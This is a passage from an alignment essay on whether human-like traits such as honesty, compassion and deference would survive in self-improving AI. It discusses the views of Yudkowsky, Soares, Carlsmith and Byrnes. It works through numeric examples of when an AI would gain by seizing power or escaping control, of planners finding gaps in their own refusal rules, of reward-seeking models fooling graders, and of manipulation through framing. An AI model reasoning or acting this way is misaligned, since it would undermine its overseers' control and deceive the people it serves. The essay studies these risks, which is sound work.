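| Humility | Keeps it while it can still be wrong | Keeps it |
| Deference | Stops when its own judgement is better | Defers even to worse judges |
| Slowness | Waits only when waiting brings it some benefit | Gives people time to respond anyway |
| Social integration | Withdraws when it can meet its own needs | Stays involved with people |
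| Concern for reputation | Loses it when nobody can reward or punish it | Still wants approval, and may manipulate people to get it |
| Affective empathy | Replaces it with a better model of people | Goes on sharing their feelings |
| Compassion | Drops it when unhappy people can't interfere | Goes on caring |

Mistakes in an agent's final goals are an exception to the first row. If training gave an agent the goal of making tiny smiling faces, as in Yudkowsky's example, the agent would see nothing wrong when judging by that goal. It would protect the goal as firmly as another agent would protect its compassion.

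The table also assumes that an agent can tell its means from its ends. Many people couldn't say whether they value honesty for itself or for what it brings them, and a trained neural network has no labels marking its values as means or ends. An agent that revised itself would have to decide whether honesty was a means or an end, and could decide either way.

Even an agent that wants to keep a trait may lose it by accident. If it can't check that an improved version will share its goals, it takes the same risk that people take in building it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that this would deter AI from improving itself. But an agent might accept the risk. Suppose each upgrade doubles what it can achieve, but has a 5 percent chance of changing its goals so much that its present self would see no value in the result. Ten upgrades would let it achieve 1,024 times as much,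 with about a 60 percent chance of keeping its goals, which is an excellent bet by its own standard. People who rely on its compassion might not want to take a 40 percent chance of losing it. Some improvements, such as running on faster hardware, carry much less of this risk.

### Why human-like behaviour might not last

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current models have human traits deeply enough to keep them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe a model's honourable way of talking as a mask and expect it to fail "under superintelligent load".

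Training selects for behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because those foods helped their ancestors survive and have children. People later invented ice cream, which satisfies the taste without serving that purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI trained on examples of kept promises would similarly acquire some preference that fitted the examples, then satisfy it in a strange and unhelpful way once it had the power to.

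They add that human honour is a poor trait to copy on its own. Keeping deals with strangers is not universal across cultures, and people cooperate because many of their values overlap. An AI that imitated honour well could still lack the other values that support it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes two further reasons from Yudkowsky and Soares. First, a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike those in its training, because it would have more options. Second, if it had a large mix of preferences, it could probably never fully satisfy at least one of them, so it could always use more matter and energy.

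Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic soon after writing the essay, thinks it quite plausible that AI systems have strange motives. But he objects that pessimists count every case of bad behaviour as evidence and ignore the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations. He also doubts the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty from human writing early in training. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but training can more easily build a motive around a concept the model already has.

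One commenter replies that good behaviour is weak evidence while an AI can't escape human control, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well. If a sincerely honest model passed a supervised test 99 percent of the time and a reward seeker passed 98 percent, a pass would barely help to tell them apart. This objection is serious for tests that a model can recognise as tests, but it matters less for behaviour that a reward seeker would have no reason to imitate, such as admitting a mistake that nobody could have discovered.

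### Rewards for sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at Astera, looks for a way to make kindness one of an AI's goals. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) is about a hypothetical AI that learns the way the human brain does. Its designers would write a reward function, the code that determines which experiences the AI learns to seek. The brain has an equivalent. One part of it makes eating rewarding when a person is hungry, and Byrnes thinks two other parts explain much of human kindness.

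What Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend is thinking about them. It makes people want to be liked and take pride in being someone their friends and heroes would admire. Both responses reverse towards enemies, which makes people enjoy an enemy's pain or want to pick a fight. Byrnes would leave these reversals out of an AI if he could.

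An AI of this kind would have neither reward unless its designers wrote it in. Byrnes expects that an AI without them would pursue whatever reward it does have with no concern for people or norms, and would lie whenever lying helps. Nobody yet knows how to write the code, which would have to detect when the AI is thinking about a person and what that person feels. This explanation applies less directly to language models, which learn to imitate people before they learn from rewards.

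Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes wants Approval Reward to counteract this by making the AI respect people's preferences and take pride in its honesty. However, wanting approval might restrain people only because they could get caught. In a debate Byrnes holds with himself as a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out. A superintelligence could be certain that nobody would. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

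The optimist replies that people try to live up to Jesus or even a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes also notices that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right. He does fear failing to be honest and correct, which matters to how he sees himself. He concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

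Byrnes's preferred design would start with a dislike of being confused. He thinks that in people like him, this grows into pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. His pessimist calls the plan convoluted and terrifying, and asks whether it could stay stable once the AI had an unprecedented ability to modify itself. Byrnes says in a footnote that he expects his plans to survive self-modification if they work at all, but that he hasn't thought about it very carefully.

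Bostrom's argument gives some support to the footnote, since an agent that was proud of its honesty would not want to become a liar. But much depends on the condition "if they work at all". Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier for an AI to learn than being honest, and an agent that took pride in seeming honest would preserve that pride just as carefully.

Byrnes also describes a dilemma about whether to let an AI's values change. If designers let all of its values change, including its opposition to torture, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in its knowledge and technology. Making some values permanent prevents moral progress, and those values may stop making sense as the AI's picture of the world changes. He finds both options hard to accept, but leans towards letting the values change and trusting the AI to protect those that matter to it. One commenter suggests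 that the AI should predict where a series of changes would lead, and refuse the first one if the series ends in torture.

Foresight of this kind would also help with gradual change in people. The malaria system might follow the villages' rule that it must consult them, but persuade them to accept slightly shorter consultations every year until the consultations stopped. Byrnes's pessimist worries that a strong desire for results would wear down social norms in this way. The optimist answers that an AI proud of respecting people would notice the pattern and object. Both agree that the outcome depends on the balance between the two rewards, and nobody knows what the right balance is.

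Another commenter argues that a risk-averse AI would cooperate with people whatever else it valued. Suppose an AI values x units of resources at 1 − e<sup>−x/100</sup>, which never exceeds 1. A guaranteed payment of 500 units is worth 0.993 to it. If an attempt to seize everything has a 99 percent chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, the attempt is worth at most 0.99, so the AI takes the payment. It would probably also keep its risk aversion when it revised itself, because the aversion is part of its goals.

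Byrnes replied that such an offer matters only while people control the AI's resources. If the AI could escape safely and earn its own income, it would not need their payment. In the example, a 99.9 percent chance of success would already change its choice. Risk aversion therefore has much the same limit as reputation, although it could be useful for an AI that people can still control.

### Refusing without sharing human motives

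Carlsmith thinks designers can aim for something easier than human-like kindness. In his view, the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares shows at most that nobody should build an AI to pursue its own favourite long-term outcome with unlimited power. Even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over, since people might get in its way. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions, have long-term aims only when those instructions call for them, and reliably refuse to do things like deceive people or resist being shut down.

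Whether an AI refuses depends on how much it would gain from power, how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how much it fears failure and how averse it is to the act itself. Suppose seizing power would make it 20 units better off than its best permitted option if the attempt worked, and 30 units worse off if it failed. Its aversion to the act counts for 10 more. With an even chance of success, the attempt is worth

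0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 − 10 = −15

and the AI refuses. With a 99 percent chance, the attempt is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 30 − 10 = 9.5, and the AI goes ahead. An AI can therefore stop behaving well as it becomes more capable without any change in its values.

Carlsmith's answer is to restrict the AI's opportunities as well as shape its motives. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. He accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that taking over would have almost no downside for an AI, so that any slight desire for power would lead it to do so. This criticism seems fair for systems with limited opportunities, but much weaker for a general superintelligence.

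The refusals he wants apply to acts, as honesty does in Grietzer's formula. An AI that refuses to lie would tell the truth now even if this led it to tell five lies later, which means people could retrain it.

The same feature means that Bostrom's argument for why an AI would protect its final goals does not apply to the trait. If an AI only avoids lying now, that motive alone gives it no reason to object to becoming a liar tomorrow. It could also build a second AI to lie on its behalf. Carlsmith recognises this second problem and answers that building a dishonest AI is itself a harmful act, which a well-designed AI would refuse. For the trait to last, the AI would also have to treat unauthorised changes to itself as harmful and refuse to make them. It would then leave its own honesty alone but let people alter it.

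Carlsmith argues that such refusals could work even if the concepts behind them differed slightly from human ones. An AI might be motivated by "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. It could still be honest whenever it mattered, just as two people can disagree about strange hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy. He thinks rejecting dishonest acts is more like recognising cats than like creating the most cat-like image possible, which would require a more exact concept because it pushes the concept to its extremes. Image classifiers can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs, although they can be fooled by specially altered pictures that would not fool a person.

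The comparison is less reassuring if the AI is also searching for ways around the refusal. Suppose its concept of a lie fails to cover one deceptive plan in a million. If the AI considers ten million deceptive plans, it will find about ten that pass, and it may prefer them because deception is effective. The ring attack on KataGo took a separate program to find, but a planner could find the gaps in its own rules. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Carlsmith accepts that the problem remains even for an AI with perfectly human concepts. He also rejects making the rules absolute, for much the same reason as D'Alessandro.

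A commenter goes further and argues that refusals produced by current training would form only an outer shell around a planner that chooses actions for their results. In people, following norms goes deeper because it is tied to how they want to see themselves, as in Byrnes's account. Developers mostly reward AIs for completing tasks, so the planner would tend to treat an order to stop as an obstacle. The commenter would prefer to give the planner itself the goal of keeping the person it works for in control. An AI that had roughly this goal might even try to correct errors in its version of the goal.

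Under that proposal, goal preservation would help keep people in control. But a powerful planner would then pursue that goal as hard as it could, so a small mistake in defining "control" might matter a great deal. Carlsmith's plan doesn't need that precision, but it leaves a conflict between the planner and its rules. He doesn't claim to have resolved it, and he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

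### Applying old concepts to new powers

A trait can also keep its name while its effect changes. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, his next essay in the series, Carlsmith argues that AIs need to extend human concepts to new cases in ways that people would endorse. Philosophers do this when they ask whether existing moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. Such questions may have no objectively correct answer, but people can still care about answering them by their own way of reasoning, even if they can't fully describe that reasoning.

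Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced AIs will be able to reason this way. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to, since an agent can understand how people would extend a concept and still extend it differently.

His main example is manipulation. Suppose the malaria system keeps its rule against manipulating people through every upgrade. At first, it can't predict how a village will respond, so it presents the facts. Later, it can predict that 90 percent of villages will consent if it begins with the deaths from malaria, but only 40 percent if it begins with the risks of the release. Both presentations are true and complete. The system now largely decides the result by choosing the order, and its old rule doesn't determine which order is fair.

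The system can't always solve this by asking people. They may not understand the case or have time to answer, and their answer may depend on how the system asks. Carlsmith thinks AIs that systematically manipulated people could permanently damage humanity's future.

He limits the claim in several ways. It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is wrong. People constantly make philosophical mistakes and usually recover from them, and an AI that was unsure could often ask. Its reasoning would only need to be close enough to human reasoning in the cases that matter. People also disagree about how to extend their concepts, so designers would have to decide whose reasoning to follow.

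This later argument brings Carlsmith and Byrnes closer to agreement. An AI may not need human feelings to refuse to do obvious harm, but in unfamiliar cases it needs some reason to care about what people would accept. Pride in being honest might give it that reason, and so might a strong disposition to follow the intent of its instructions. Neither has yet been tested in an agent with superhuman powers of persuasion.

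### How far trained character spreads

Researchers can test part of the surface argument by training a trait in one setting and looking for it in another. Carlsmith wants them to do a great deal of this, training an AI to pick the options that fit its instructions in one range of cases and then checking what it picks in others. Developers could also train a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas, then test how it behaves when it faces one itself.

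If the model then behaved better in its own dilemmas, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain why learning about other people's choices had affected its own. If training it directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved only its score on that test, the result would fit their idea that a model learns surface behavior that matches its training examples. Even the first result would provide little evidence about how a superintelligence with real power would behave.

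A model trained on a test may pass it without having the trait, so Carlsmith suggests keeping some tests out of training. He expects thorough testing to reveal strange motives reasonably well, provided the model isn't deliberately hiding them.

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. The more varied the tasks, the more this training should favour strategies that work in many environments over tricks that work in only one.

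As a simplified example, suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of practice, and each success multiplies the odds that it will use the same strategy again by 1.01. If all the rounds take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can succeed 1,000 times, which multiplies its odds by about 21,000. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick can succeed only ten times, and its odds rise by about 10 percent. A strategy that works everywhere can still succeed in all 1,000 rounds.

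Variety could therefore help some of the traits in the table. Checking one's work and looking for missing information are useful in almost every task. Compassion spreads only if the training rewards it, and many tasks, such as repairing software, give a model no chance to show it. Honesty may do well until the training includes a grader that the model can fool. If honest work succeeds in 90 of the 100 environments, and doing whatever the grader rewards succeeds in all of them, the reward-seeking strategy gets 100 more successes and is favoured by a factor of about 2.7.

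An agent that later became able to change itself would start with whatever this training had taught it. If it had learned to value honesty, it would have a reason to correct its behavior in the ten cases where it had learned to cheat, but if it had learned to value reward, it would stay honest in the other ninety only while honesty earned it reward.
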